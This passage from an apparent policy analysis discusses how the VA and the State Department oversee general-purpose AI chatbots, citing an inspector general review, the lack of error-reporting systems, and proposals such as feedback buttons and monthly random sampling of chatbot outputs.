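The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gives its staff two general chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, for work that may involve patient information. The VA inspector general's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* found that VA had not classified either tool as high-impact. VA had classified Ambient AI Scribe, a specialized tool that helps with clinical notes, as high-impact, so it had to be tested before deployment and overseen by humans.

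Leaders at VA compared the chatbots to search engines and emphasized that users were responsible for what they did with the answers. This is partly reasonable, since nobody can write a safety assessment for every question a nurse might ask. But a search engine mostly links to pages that other people wrote, while a chatbot produces new text that can go straight into a patient's file. If a chatbot leaves a penicillin allergy out of its summary of a long medical history, the summary may still look complete to the next doctor who reads it.

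The inspector general also found that VA had no specific way to report safety problems with AI-written documents, and that the people overseeing the chatbots had limited contact with VA's National Center for Patient Safety. A doctor who noticed the missing allergy could correct that one file, but without such reports, VA might never learn that the same thing was happening at other hospitals. The review's summary describes a risk to patients but no injuries, which is limited reassurance because VA had no reporting system designed to find them.

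The inspector general recommended that VA define which clinical uses it permits, consider applying the scribe's safeguards to the chatbots, and add AI to its existing safety programs. VA agreed in principle with the first recommendation and fully with the other two. All three were still listed as open on the inspector general's page. The recommendation to define permitted uses may be the most useful to other agencies. VA could let a chatbot explain a medical term but require a second check when it summarizes a patient's history, so it would not have to treat every conversation as dangerous.

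State could have a similar problem, because its chatbot is also a general tool that people may use for serious decisions. Nextgov reported that the department advises agencies to let users create new AI tools after launch, combine functions in one interface, and measure impact through surveys and focus groups. MeriTalk's account adds support from leaders, targeted training, communications, and performance measurement. The department also treats launch as one stage in a product's development, followed by maintenance and improvement.

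These steps are good for finding out whether people like a tool and where they get stuck, but they are much less likely to reveal an error that nobody noticed. An officer who received a fluent but wrong translation may report in a survey that it saved her two hours. State has software for monitoring StateChat's answers, but the press accounts of the playbook describe no system for reporting harmful errors and no regular human review of answers after launch.

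An agency could add both without much expense. StateChat already had a feedback button during its alpha test, and a similar button could let users report that a wrong answer had affected a decision. Someone outside the development team would read those reports. Each month, qualified staff could also check 200 randomly chosen translations and summaries against the originals. If 1 percent of all translations and summaries contained a serious error, the staff would have about an 87 percent chance of finding at least one. For rarer errors, the agency would need a larger sample or one focused on work where mistakes do the most harm.

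Classifying a use as high-impact doesn't guarantee that an agency will monitor it. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories lacked some of the required information about how agencies were managing the risks. Some agencies may have managed the risks without reporting it, but outsiders, including agencies that want to copy their safeguards, can't tell which ones did.

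### Who has used the playbook

The articles by Nextgov, MeriTalk and Smith do not name any agency that has used the playbook or quote an outside critic, which is unsurprising because they appeared soon after its release. The closest thing to criticism is an argument in The Foreign Service Journal against expensive custom tools, published before the playbook.

The Technology Modernization Fund counts the shareable guidance as a benefit to the entire government, but most of that benefit will depend on what other agencies do with it. Learning whether an agency can follow the whole course will take years. One that began the groundwork in July 2026 would not reach its alpha test until mid-2028 at the earliest. Agencies already testing a chatbot could provide evidence much sooner. For example, they could try State's approach to user support in some offices and compare how many people still use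 the tool three months later there and in other offices.
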